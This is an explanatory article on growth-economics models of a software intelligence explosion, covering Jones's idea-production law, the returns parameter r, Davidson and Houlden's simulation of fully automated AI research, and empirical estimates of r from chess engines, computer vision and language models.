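# Economic growth models of a software intelligence explosion and the AI R&amp;D progress multiplier

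## How growth economics models the production of ideas

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems improve AI software, the improved systems do the next round of research faster, and progress keeps accelerating without anyone adding chips or human researchers. AI companies already use AI for parts of this research, such as writing code and running experiments. People often confuse whether AI speeds up AI progress with whether it makes that progress keep accelerating. If AI tools triple a laboratory's pace of research, that is a one-time increase. Any further speed-up depends on how much the faster research improves the tools and how hard the next improvements are to find.

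Growth models in economics describe how research effort produces new ideas and how the stock of existing ideas helps or hinders the search for more. Economists had studied these questions for decades before researchers began applying the models to AI research done by AI itself, around 2017. The models also help to interpret the "AI R&D progress multiplier", which the forecast *AI 2027* popularized in 2025. The multiplier is how many times faster software progress is with AI help than with human researchers alone. It measures the speed-up at one moment, so researchers need a growth model to work out whether that speed-up leads to further speed-ups.

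### The step that Good left out

The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later authors usually date it to 1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord notes that the argument implicitly repeats this step, with one AI system creating a second, which creates a third, each better at AI research than its maker.

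Good's claim that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion is too strong. A better designer may face a harder design problem, and Good doesn't compare the gain in ability with the added difficulty. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object that the explosion may never come if ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input holds the process back.

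For example, suppose an AI system does all the research on its own software, a system twice as good does research twice as fast, and the first doubling takes 12 months. If the second doubling requires three times as much work as the first, the improved system needs 18 months for it, because it works only twice as fast. If it requires only one and a half times as much work, the system needs 9 months. The table extends this calculation to later doublings.

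| Work for each doubling, relative to the one before | Length of successive doublings (months) | Pattern of growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 | Slower than exponential |
| 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Exponential |
| 1.5 times | 12, 9, 6.75, 5.1 | Faster than exponential, with a finite-time singularity |

Every row satisfies Good's premise that each system can design a better one. Only the bottom row produces an explosion.

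### Growth, acceleration and singularities

The growth rate of a quantity is its percentage change per year. A quantity that goes from 100 to 110 to 121 grows exponentially, at a constant rate of 10 per cent, even though it gains 10 units in the first year and 11 in the second. Acceleration here means that the growth rate itself rises, as when a quantity goes from 100 to 110 to 132, growing by 10 per cent and then by 20. Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining only if the technology's growth rate is higher when its level is higher, with all outside inputs held constant. This excludes progress that speeds up because a company buys more chips every year.

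For some accelerating processes, the solution of the growth equation reaches infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. In the bottom row of the table, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into 12 + 9 + 6.75 + … = 48 months. Ord doubts that anyone working in the field believes a real technology would do this. Researchers who use such equations expect them to stop fitting before then, when an effect too small to matter at first takes over, much as overcrowding ends exponential growth in an animal population. Such an equation can still describe progress well across many doublings.

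Progress can accelerate without reaching a singularity. If the nth doubling took 12/n months, the first four would take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months. The growth rate would rise without limit, but so would the total time, so there would be no date by which infinitely many doublings had occurred. This sequence runs ahead of the singular one in the table at first, and its doublings are longer only from the ninth onwards. A short record of accelerating progress is therefore poor evidence of a singularity.

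### Two kinds of elasticity

Economists measure the strength of each link in these models by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input, with other inputs held constant. If the elasticity of discoveries with respect to researchers is 0.5, one per cent more researchers produce about half a per cent more discoveries. For large changes, the elasticity works as an exponent, so doubling the number of researchers multiplies discoveries by 2^0.5, or about 1.41, and quadrupling it doubles discoveries.

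The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio in which a cost-minimising buyer uses two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. If computing becomes 10 per cent cheaper relative to researchers' time, a laboratory will use about 5 per cent more computing per researcher if σ is 0.5, and about 20 per cent more if σ is 2.

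The value of σ greatly affects output when one input grows and the other does not. Suppose a laboratory uses one unit of researchers (L) and one unit of computing (K), weighted equally, to produce one unit of research. If the inputs are perfect substitutes, output is the average, (K + L)/2, and a hundredfold increase in computing raises research to 50.5. If σ is 1, output is √(KL), and the same increase raises research to 10. If σ is 0.5, output is 2KL/(K + L). Ten times the computing then gives 1.82 units of research, a hundred times gives 1.98, and output stays below 2 however much computing is added. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits output, which is why σ matters so much in disputes about bottlenecks in AI research.

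### From Romer to Jones

Modern growth theory starts from the fact that ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves it available to everyone else. Paul Romer put this property at the centre of a 1990 paper. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, illustrates it with computers. Giving a million workers a computer each takes a million computers, but somebody needs to write the code for a spreadsheet only once. Average income therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, but on the number of machines per person.

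In Romer's model, the growth rate of the stock of ideas is proportional to the number of researchers. Doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate, and a constant number sustains exponential growth forever. Romer assumed that a one per cent improvement takes the same effort however advanced the technology already is, but he regarded it as an open empirical question whether research opportunities would peter out.

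The Stanford economist Charles Jones argued that the record already contradicted the model. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, found the predicted effect of scale inconsistent with data from industrialised economies, and proposed a modified law that most models of automated AI research still use:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology. In the AI models it usually stands for algorithmic efficiency, so doubling A halves the computation needed for a given level of performance. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the increase in A per unit of time. R is research effort, which for Jones means researchers and for later authors can also include AI labour and computing for experiments. The constant δ is the productivity of that effort, and its size depends on the units used.

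The exponent λ, the duplication parameter, is the elasticity of the rate of discovery with respect to research effort at a given moment. It is usually below one because people working in parallel pursue some of the same ideas and get in one another's way, which economists call the "stepping on toes" effect. With λ = 0.5, quadrupling the staff doubles the rate of discovery.

The exponent β, the idea-difficulty parameter, is easiest to read after dividing both sides by A, which turns the law into an equation for the growth rate:

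growth rate of A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

If research effort is constant, each one per cent rise in A lowers A's growth rate by about β per cent. Setting β to zero and λ to one gives Romer's model. When β is between zero and one, earlier discoveries help researchers add more to A each year in absolute terms, but this yearly addition grows more slowly than A, so the percentage growth rate falls. When β is one, the absolute gain per year is constant, and when β is above one, it shrinks.

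So constant effort yields slowing growth whenever β is positive. Solving the equation with R fixed gives a growth rate of g₀/(1 + β·g₀·t) after t years, where g₀ is the initial growth rate. The table applies this formula to a technology that starts at a level of 1 and initially grows by 10 per cent a year, compounded continuously.

| β | Growth rate after 10 years | Growth rate after 50 years | Level of A after 50 years |
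| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 148 |
| 0.2 | 8.3% | 5% | 32 |
| 1 | 5% | 1.7% | 6 |
| 3 | 2.5% | 0.6% | 2.5 |

American corn comes close to a real example of β = 1. According to an essay in an OECD volume, US agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, while yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year. Because yields climbed from about 100 bushels to about 150, annual growth fell from 1.5 per cent to 1.0 per cent. Jones's law fits this case whether or not we say that ideas for better corn became harder to find. Some economists would say they did not, since the same number of researchers kept producing the same number of extra bushels, but this disagreement is largely about wording. The question of acceleration depends on the percentage growth rate.

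Technology can still grow exponentially under Jones's law if effort keeps growing too. Let R grow at a constant rate n. The term R^λ then pushes the growth rate of A up by λn per cent a year, and the term A^(−β) drags it down by β times whatever the growth rate of A currently is. If A grows too fast, the drag exceeds the push and growth slows; if A grows too slowly, the push wins. Growth settles where the two are equal, which gives

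long-run growth rate of A = λn/β

With λ = 0.75, β = 1.5 and research effort growing at n = 4 per cent a year, technology grows by λn/β = 2 per cent a year in the long run. A single large increase in the number of researchers raises growth temporarily and leaves technology permanently more advanced than it would have been, but the growth rate gradually returns to 2 per cent.

For a whole economy, the number of researchers cannot outgrow the population for ever, so n is ultimately the rate of population growth. An economy can take a long time to reach that point. Jones's 2021 accounting attributes only about 20 per cent of US growth since 1950 to population growth, and most of the rest to rising education, a better allocation of talent and resources, and a growing share of people in research. None of these can rise indefinitely. Jones argues that better education cannot keep making up for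 a lack of additional researchers, because twenty years of schooling makes a person more productive by some fixed factor, and the next generation gets the same factor from its own twenty years. For the quality of researchers to grow steadily, people would have to learn twice as much per hour because their parents knew twice as much, and he sees essentially no evidence for that.

### How much harder ideas have become

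*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) contains the best-known measurements of this effect. It compares research effort with the growth it produced in the US economy as a whole and in a range of industries, products and firms. In almost every case, effort rose substantially and research productivity, meaning growth per unit of effort, fell sharply.

Bloom and colleagues' main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. This growth rate of about 35 per cent a year held steady for decades. In Romer's model, steady growth would imply a constant number of researchers, but Bloom and colleagues found that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Jones observes that if β were zero, this increase in research effort would have raised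 the growth rate of chip density 18-fold.

The long-run formula gives an estimate of β from these figures. An 18-fold rise in effort since 1971 is about 7 per cent a year. Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity in chips has fallen at the same rate. If λ is one, β = n/g = 7/35, or 0.2, the value Jones reports. For the whole US economy, where growth has been slow and the increase in research large, the same calculation gives a β of about 3.

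With λ equal to one, each doubling of A takes 2^β times as much research as the one before. Each doubling of chip density (β = 0.2) therefore took about 15 per cent more research than the last, while each doubling of US productivity (β = 3) would take eight times as much. In the imaginary example of an AI system that researches its own software, progress accelerated only if each doubling took less than twice as much research as the one before. There is strong evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, but whether automated research would accelerate depends on how much harder they get, which varies widely between technologies.

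When effort and technology both follow steady trends, the data determine only the ratio of λ to β. If λ were 0.5 instead of one, the same data would imply a β of 0.1 for chips and 1.5 for the economy. Falling research productivity also has other possible causes. For example, a profession may recruit less able people as it expands, making ideas look harder to find than they are. The size of β also depends on what A measures, because a measure that grows faster for the same underlying progress yields a smaller β. The chip estimate would change if A measured something other than transistor density, so researchers cannot apply it to AI software without a new measurement.

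### Ideas, people and an older feedback loop

Jones's law assumes that the population, and therefore research effort, grows at a rate that doesn't depend on technology. This was false for most of history. Better farming fed more people, some of whom came up with new ideas about farming.

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a model of this loop from two assumptions. The first, from Romer, is that the growth rate of technology is proportional to the population, because each person has the same chance of inventing something useful. The second, from Thomas Malthus, is that population expands until income per head falls back to subsistence, so technology determines how many people the land can support. Because population follows technology, its growth rate must also be proportional to its size, so doubling the population doubles its percentage growth rate.

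The history fits fairly well. In the estimates Kremer compiled, about 125,000 people lived a million years ago, and the population was growing by 0.0003 per cent a year. By the year 1 there were 170 million people, growing by about 0.06 per cent a year, and in the 1960s there were three billion, growing by 2 per cent. The fit is loose, since population rose about 18-fold between the year 1 and 1960 while its growth rate rose about 36-fold, and Kremer acknowledges measurement error in the data. He also compared societies that had no technological contact with one another and found that those with larger initial populations had faster growth in technology and population.

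An equation of this form has a finite-time singularity. If population starts at p₀ with a growth rate of g₀, the solution is p₀/(1 − g₀t), which becomes infinite after 1/g₀ years. Population was growing at 2 per cent a year in 1960, so the equation, which roughly fits a million years of history, implies an infinite population fifty years later, in 2010. Instead, growth rates levelled off and began to decline. Kremer's explanation is that population cannot adjust instantly. Once technology improved faster than people could multiply, incomes rose above subsistence, and at high incomes population growth falls as people become richer. Better technology then stopped producing proportionally more people, which ended the feedback between population and technology.

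The loop can accelerate growth even without Romer's generous assumption that β is zero. When Kremer used Jones's law instead, with β = 1, population growth was still proportional to population raised to a power of about two-thirds, so it still accelerated. The feedback was weaker because ideas were harder to find, but it continued because each improvement in technology supported a more than proportional rise in the number of potential inventors. A large enough β cancels the feedback. The exponent falls to zero, and growth is only exponential, if β is 3, the value Jones gives for the modern US economy, and land's share of output is one-third, Kremer's generous figure.

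AI labour could restore the link between the growth of ideas and the number of researchers. In Ord's formulation, the quantity of AI research labour is the computing devoted to research multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. Rising incomes do not reduce their number. Jones also allows that growth could speed up if machines replace people in producing ideas. R would then rise with A, as it did in Kremer's agrarian world. Whether it rose fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas would depend on the ratio λ/β, which is called r in the literature on automated AI research.

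## AI research fully automated on fixed hardware: Eth, Davidson and Houlden

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether progress would keep accelerating once AI systems did all the research on AI software, with hardware held constant from that point on. They define software as everything except computing power, including training methods, data, and the tools and prompts that developers build around a trained model.

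### Deriving the threshold

Let C be the computing power available to run AI researchers, so that the amount of AI labour is C·A, as in Ord's formulation. If AI labour is the only input to research, R equals C·A, and Jones's law becomes

dA/dt = δ · (C·A)^λ · A^(1−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives

growth rate of A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

Since C is constant, only the last term can change. Its exponent is λ − β because each one per cent rise in A speeds up discovery by λ per cent, by supplying more AI labour, and slows growth by β per cent, by making the next improvement harder to find. Growth therefore speeds up as A rises if r = λ/β is greater than one, is exponential if r equals one, and slows down if r is less than one.

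Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. This equals λ/β when research effort grows exponentially, because in the long run technology then grows λ/β times as fast as effort, and cumulative research doubles as often as effort does. The definition is useful because researchers can estimate r from data on past human research, before AI research is automated.

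Estimating r this way assumes that Jones's law will still hold when AI does the work. Eth and Davidson think the law is more plausible than the alternatives, but they concede that much of the evidence for it is indirect and that being wrong about it could overturn their conclusion.

They also need a way to count improvements in AI's capability as well as reductions in the compute needed to run it. They count an improvement as a doubling of software if it raises research output as much as doubling the number of AI workers would. Under this rule, A measures more than algorithmic efficiency in the strict sense, and its value depends on a judgement about how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth.

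### How quickly progress speeds up or slows down

The time software takes to double is inversely proportional to its growth rate. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, which is the same as 2^(λ(1/r − 1)).

Suppose λ is one and the first doubling takes a month. If r is 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, so the next three take about 21, 15 and 11 days. Any number of doublings would fit within 3.4 months, so the equation implies a finite-time singularity if nothing intervenes. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last, and the fifth takes two months.

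Progress can be fast for a while even when r is below one. Eth and Davidson work out a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year. They guess that this is roughly as fast as the most advanced AI improves today with the help of growing hardware. Progress would then slow, but the systems would already be far more capable than the ones that first automated AI research.

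These examples ignore duplicated effort. Whether progress accelerates depends on r, but how sharply it accelerates also depends on λ. If λ is low, extra AI workers add little. For r to stay the same, β must also be low, so both effects are weak and the pace changes slowly. The table shows the length of each doubling relative to the one before.

| r | λ = 1 | λ = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.05 |
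| 1.2 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

If r is 2, the pace of progress doubles after two doublings of software when λ is 1, but only after nearly seven when λ is 0.3. People who agree that r is above 1 can therefore disagree about whether software progress would look like an explosion.

### From full automation to a faster start

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) try to estimate how much progress such an explosion would produce and how quickly. Full automation could involve AI systems that vary widely in number and ability, so they define it as the point at which AI can replace every researcher at an AI company with 30 AI systems that are each as able as the researcher and think 30 times as fast. This multiplies research labour by 900.

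Their equation for research effort has two inputs, AI labour (L) and computing for experiments (C):

R = L^α · C^(1−α)

(They also include constants that fix the units.) The exponent α is the elasticity of research effort with respect to labour. The formula has an elasticity of substitution of one, so a shortage of computing slows research but does not cap it. Other economists dispute this assumption. Only labour grows with software, so λα replaces λ in the derivation and r becomes λα/β. Davidson and Houlden's central values are λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, which give an r of 1.2. If research needed no computing for experiments, α would be one and r would be 2.4.

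The same formula gives an estimate of how much faster software progress would become on the day of full automation. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8. Having them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5. The exponent for speed is larger because a faster researcher doesn't duplicate anyone else's work. Together, these changes amount to a 900-fold increase in labour and a progress multiplier of about 15, relative to the recent pace of human research.

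Davidson and Houlden compared this figure with estimates from five AI researchers. Using the same definition of full automation, the researchers estimated that AI progress as a whole would speed up by a factor of between 2 and 20, with a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent progress came from software and half from more or better computing, so a fivefold speed-up overall needs a tenfold speed-up in software. When the researchers estimated each source of improvement separately, such as fewer bugs or smaller experiments, their answers implied a factor of 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower central value of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easier improvements before full automation.

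### The limits to software efficiency

The value of r cannot stay above one indefinitely, because further research on fixed hardware must eventually stop producing gains. For example, no program could make a pocket calculator think like an expert. Davidson and Houlden estimate the distance to this limit in two stages, both measured by how efficiently a system learns.

The first stage goes from the learning efficiency of early automated researchers to that of humans. A person's learning up to the age of 30 takes about 10^24 arithmetic operations, if the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 a second. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first AI able to automate AI research takes 10^28 operations, which would make it 10,000 times less efficient at learning than a person. Because both numbers are uncertain, Davidson and Houlden use a range from 100 to a million for this efficiency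 gap.

The second stage goes from human learning to the best possible learning. Davidson and Houlden listed ways an ideal learner could outdo the brain and guessed the gain from each.

| Advantage over human learning | Guessed gain in efficiency |
| --- | --- |
| Much more data relative to the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More time spent on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better material | 3 to 300 times |
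| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the advantages of the ablest people | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The first row has the most supporting argument. Developers train language models on roughly 20 pieces of data for each adjustable parameter. The brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, counting one a second. If the same rule applied to brains, which it may not, people would have far too little training data because they don't live long enough.

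Multiplying the gains together gives 4 to 14 factors of ten. Davidson and Houlden reduced the upper figure to 10 because it seemed extremely high and because some of the advantages may overlap. With the first stage added, the limits are 6 to 16 factors of ten above the first fully automated researchers. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this corresponds to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates. That would far exceed any gain documented so far. Davidson and Houlden cite a hundredfold gain over three years in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. However, that gain measures how much less compute developers need to reproduce a fixed ability, and they expect less room for improvement there.

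### The simulation

The model itself is short. Writing p for λα, each step works as follows.

1. Double the level of software, and move the clock forward by the current doubling time.
2. Multiply the doubling time by 2^(p(1/r − 1)).
3. Subtract a fixed amount from r, chosen so that r reaches zero when software reaches its limit.

The steps then repeat. Davidson and Houlden put the recent doubling time of software at three months. They start from an estimate that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months, shorten this to six months to include improvements made after training, and halve that because a more capable model is worth more to research than extra copies of the old one. Dividing three months by the initial speed-up gives the first doubling time in the simulation.

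They then run the model many times, drawing its inputs at random from these ranges.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r at full automation | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the limits, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

With every input at its median, the first doubling takes about 11 days. Davidson and Houlden convert years of progress into doublings at four a year, which puts the limits 44 doublings away. As a result, r falls by 0.027 with each doubling and drops below one after eight. By then each doubling takes just under 10 days, so the pace is only about a sixth faster than at the start. Progress then slows, and the 24th doubling takes more than three weeks. Even if the limits were twice as far away, the pace would peak at only about a third above its starting level.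 In a typical run, almost all the extra speed therefore comes from the initial jump.

The 24 doublings take about ten months in this run. At the recent rate they would have taken six years. Davidson and Houlden count six years of software progress as three years of AI progress, because software supplied only half of recent AI progress. Their main results are measured in years of AI progress.

| AI progress achieved | Within one year | Within four months |
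| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

For comparison, GPT-2 came out three years before ChatGPT, which came out three years before o3, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model. Davidson and Houlden conclude that AI progress could easily average more than three times its recent speed over a year and might exceed ten times. They rule out thirty times unless AI moves to a radically different paradigm, because software would need to improve by about 30 orders of magnitude. They roughly estimate a 20 per cent chance of an explosion faster than the median forecast behind *AI 2027*. Their broad conclusion stayed the same in versions in which AI systems need retraining or speed up research gradually before full automation.

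The one-year figures are weak evidence about whether progress accelerates. To produce three years of AI progress in one year without more computing power, software must improve at an average of six times its recent speed. The initial speed-up exceeds six in 60 per cent of draws, and it exceeds 20, the factor needed for ten years of progress, in 17 per cent. If the pace stayed at its initial level, the probabilities would be almost the same as those in the table, because runs that accelerate and runs that slow down roughly cancel out.

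Acceleration matters more over four months. Making three years of progress in that time requires an average speed-up of 18. The initial jump exceeds 18 in only 21 per cent of draws, which is about half the simulated probability of making that much progress. Ten years of progress in four months requires an average speed-up of 60, which is above the range for the initial jump, so every run that achieves it must accelerate.

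### How much the guesses matter

In an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that the equations and random draws looked far more rigorous than the evidence behind the inputs. The reader asked why better learning material should improve efficiency by up to 300 times and not by 3,000 or 3 million, and found nothing in the paper to rule out the larger figures. Much of the evidence on the initial speed-up came from five people's guesses. The reader worried that people who saw only the headline would think the forecast was well supported because the model was formal.

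Davidson replied that the model was only four lines of code and most of the paper's length came from estimating each input in several ways. Running the simulation showed what his guesses implied and let anyone who disagreed substitute their own. The paper already called the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and warned readers not to trust its exact numbers. But he agreed that the limits were especially uncertain and that it would be fair to use a much wider range, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely. He also removed the word "exactly" from a sentence describing the paper as an evaluation of how dramatic an explosion would be.

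Another reader thought the upper limit might be too low, so Davidson reran the model with up to 16 factors of ten between human learning and the best possible learning, instead of 10. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed. The chance of ten years in one year rose by about ten percentage points, and the chance of fifteen years in four months rose from almost nothing to about 10 per cent. The objection about limits therefore applies mainly to the forecasts of extreme outcomes.

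That more modest forecast depends on a different guess, the range of the initial speed-up. If the range were 1 to 16 instead of 2 to 32, the initial speed-up would exceed six in only 35 per cent of draws. The evidence on the initial speed-up is mainly researchers' opinions and a formula whose exponents are themselves assumptions. Davidson and Houlden say they know of no good evidence on the value of λ.

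*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay by Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, proposes experiments as a remedy. Estimates of r can at least start from a historical record. Davidson and Houlden started with an estimate of 1.4 from image recognition, then adjusted it up and down by factors of up to two to reach their central value of 1.2.

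## Measuring the returns to software research: from chess engines to language models

Davidson and Houlden's starting value of 1.4 for r is one of a few estimates based on the history of human research. Each compares how fast some kind of software improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew. The estimates fall on both sides of 1. Those for language models depend heavily on what counts as research effort and as an improvement.

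### Dividing one growth rate by another

When research effort grows at a constant rate g_R, Jones's law leads to a steady path on which efficiency grows λ/β times as fast. If g_A is the growth rate of efficiency on that path, then

r = λ/β = g_A / g_R

In computer vision, the computation needed to classify images with a given accuracy halved about every 9 months between 2012 and 2022, while the number of people publishing on the subject doubled about every 13 months. Efficiency grew 13/9 times as fast as effort, so r is about 1.4.

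This method needs only two growth rates, which is often all that researchers have. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) calls it the naive method and shows that it can be badly wrong when a field has not yet reached its steady path. A young field may improve quickly for years because the easy ideas are still available. Dividing the growth rates then attributes all of that improvement to growth in research effort.

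### The chess engine Stockfish

Erdil and colleagues' main software example is Stockfish, an open-source chess program with unusually good records. Its developers estimate how much each update improves its Elo, the rating scale for chess players. More computing time also raises the rating by a known amount, so Erdil and colleagues could convert each gain into an equivalent saving in computation. A gain of about 99 Elo points corresponds to a doubling of efficiency. This gave them 255 measurements of A between 2013 and the early 2020s. They measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the shared platform where developers test proposed changes.

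Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent, so the naive method gives an r of 2.4. Erdil and colleagues instead fitted Jones's law to the whole record. They added random variation to the law and allowed for sudden jumps, because Stockfish improved abruptly in 2020 when its developers introduced a small neural network to evaluate positions. The exponents that make the observed history most probable are a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, which give an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15.

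This is about a third of the naive estimate. With an r of 0.83, effort that grows by 23 per cent a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 per cent. Under the fitted law, the rest of Stockfish's growth was temporary and came from starting when improvements were still easy. The exponents also imply that the gap between actual and sustainable growth takes nearly eight years to halve once growth is close to its steady rate, so a record of about a decade is too short for the naive method.

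If AI did all the research and research effort rose in proportion to efficiency, these exponents would make each doubling take about 6 per cent longer than the last. However, the estimate is little more than one standard error below 1, the threshold for acceleration, so the chess data do not rule out acceleration.

The data do provide evidence that testing affects progress. If testing had no effect, including it would improve the fit this much by chance only about 4 times in 1,000. When Erdil and colleagues ran the same check on Bloom and colleagues' figures for the US economy, they could not reject the possibility that research effort had no effect, so those figures alone don't show that more researchers raised productivity. The two series rise together so closely that 67 years of data carry about as much information about λ and β separately as three independent observations would.

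Even for chess, cause and effect are hard to separate, because developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas. Erdil and colleagues found no way to correct for this. Fishtest also counts experiments, which use computing power, rather than programmers' hours, so the estimate measures the effect of running more tests. AI programmers with a fixed number of computers might propose many more changes than they could test.

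### Fields with a single observation

Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years for each of four other kinds of software. They measured effort by the number of authors publishing on each subject, using OpenAlex, a database of academic work. One growth rate cannot determine all the unknowns in Jones's law, so they started from a deliberately vague assumption about r, with 90 per cent of the probability between 0.03 and 37, and updated it using that rate.

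| Software | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for problems in logic) | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

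All four medians exceed 1, but the evidence is thin. For the highest estimate, which is for SAT solvers, Erdil and colleagues inferred the doubling time from another team's finding that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, and from the usual two-year doubling time for chips. The ranges also assume that Jones's law holds and that author counts track effort, and a single observation cannot test either assumption.

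Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives most weight to Stockfish, where the data are best. But *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, uses a default value of 1.25 for software, citing the same study. Using 1.25 instead of 0.83 changes the predicted outcome from slowing progress to accelerating progress when AI labour is the only input.

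### Two estimates for language models

Ho and Whitfill extended the method to language models in their 2025 essay. They measured effort by the number of published papers and estimated r at 1.89 for language models, with a 90 per cent range from 1.07 to 3.21, and at 1.26 for computer vision, with a range from 0.73 to 2.09. The range for language models is entirely above 1, which on its face is the strongest statistical support so far for a software intelligence explosion.

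Their second estimate for language models points the other way. It replaces papers with the staff and computing power of OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. If K is compute, L is staff, and ε is the elasticity of research effort with respect to compute, effort grows at a weighted average of the two growth rates, and

λ/β = g_A / (ε·g_K + (1 − ε)·g_L)

Ho and Whitfill estimate annual growth rates of 1.3 for compute, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for software efficiency. These rates are continuously compounded, so compute grew about 3.7-fold each year, staff 2.3-fold and efficiency 3-fold. They inferred ε from OpenAI's budget, assuming that in a competitive market an input's share of spending equals its elasticity. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, which puts the compute share at 59 per cent. A fuller accounting that includes stock given to research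 staff puts it at about 75 per cent, and Ho and Whitfill use the average, 0.67. Their estimate of the returns to software research is therefore 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85), or about 0.95.

Counting staff as the only input would have raised the estimate to 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3. OpenAI's compute grew faster than its staff, so the calculation would have attributed the extra compute's contribution to staff growth. Estimates that count only authors have the same weakness if the authors' compute was growing faster than their number.

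A software intelligence explosion holds compute fixed, so we have to multiply λ/β by labour's exponent, as in Davidson and Houlden's model. Here that exponent is about one-third, which Ho and Whitfill observe puts all their central estimates below 1. For example, 1.89 becomes 0.63, and 0.95 becomes 0.32. Davidson and Houlden's exponent of 0.5 would give 0.95 and 0.48 instead. The value of r at fixed compute therefore depends as much on the relative importance of labour and compute as on how hard ideas are to find.

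Neither measure of effort captures everyone whose work improved language models. The measure based on language papers omits research in neighbouring fields. For example, modern language models rely on residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and owe much to computer vision. The measure based on OpenAI's staff and computers omits the academic research that OpenAI builds on. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic effort grew more slowly than OpenAI's. If so, including it would lower the growth rate of effort and raise the second estimate.

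### How fast software improves

The growth rate of efficiency is just as uncertain because nobody observes it directly. Cunningham and colleagues explain that researchers usually estimate it as a residual, the improvement in AI capabilities left over after accounting for increases in training compute.

The rate of 3 times a year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They gathered results on how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard collections of text, and fitted an equation in which a model's error depends on its size, the amount of training data and the year. The effect of the year represents better algorithms. The compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, so it fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. This estimate covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict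 text, but leaves out later fine-tuning and techniques such as prompting a model to reason step by step.

The original 95 per cent interval ran from about 1.8 to 6.3 times a year. Parker Whitfill later found a bug in the code. The bug had hardly affected the numbers, but a recalculation with updated data widened the interval to between 1.5 and 64 times a year.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated that software efficiency grew about 3.5-fold a year, using a different measure of performance: the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the time a person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. Within two families of models that share the same algorithms, they found that one per cent more training compute lengthened the time horizon by about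 0.45 per cent. At that rate, a time horizon that doubles every seven months requires effective compute to grow about 14-fold a year. Training compute grew roughly fourfold a year, so they attributed the remaining factor of about 3.5 to better software.

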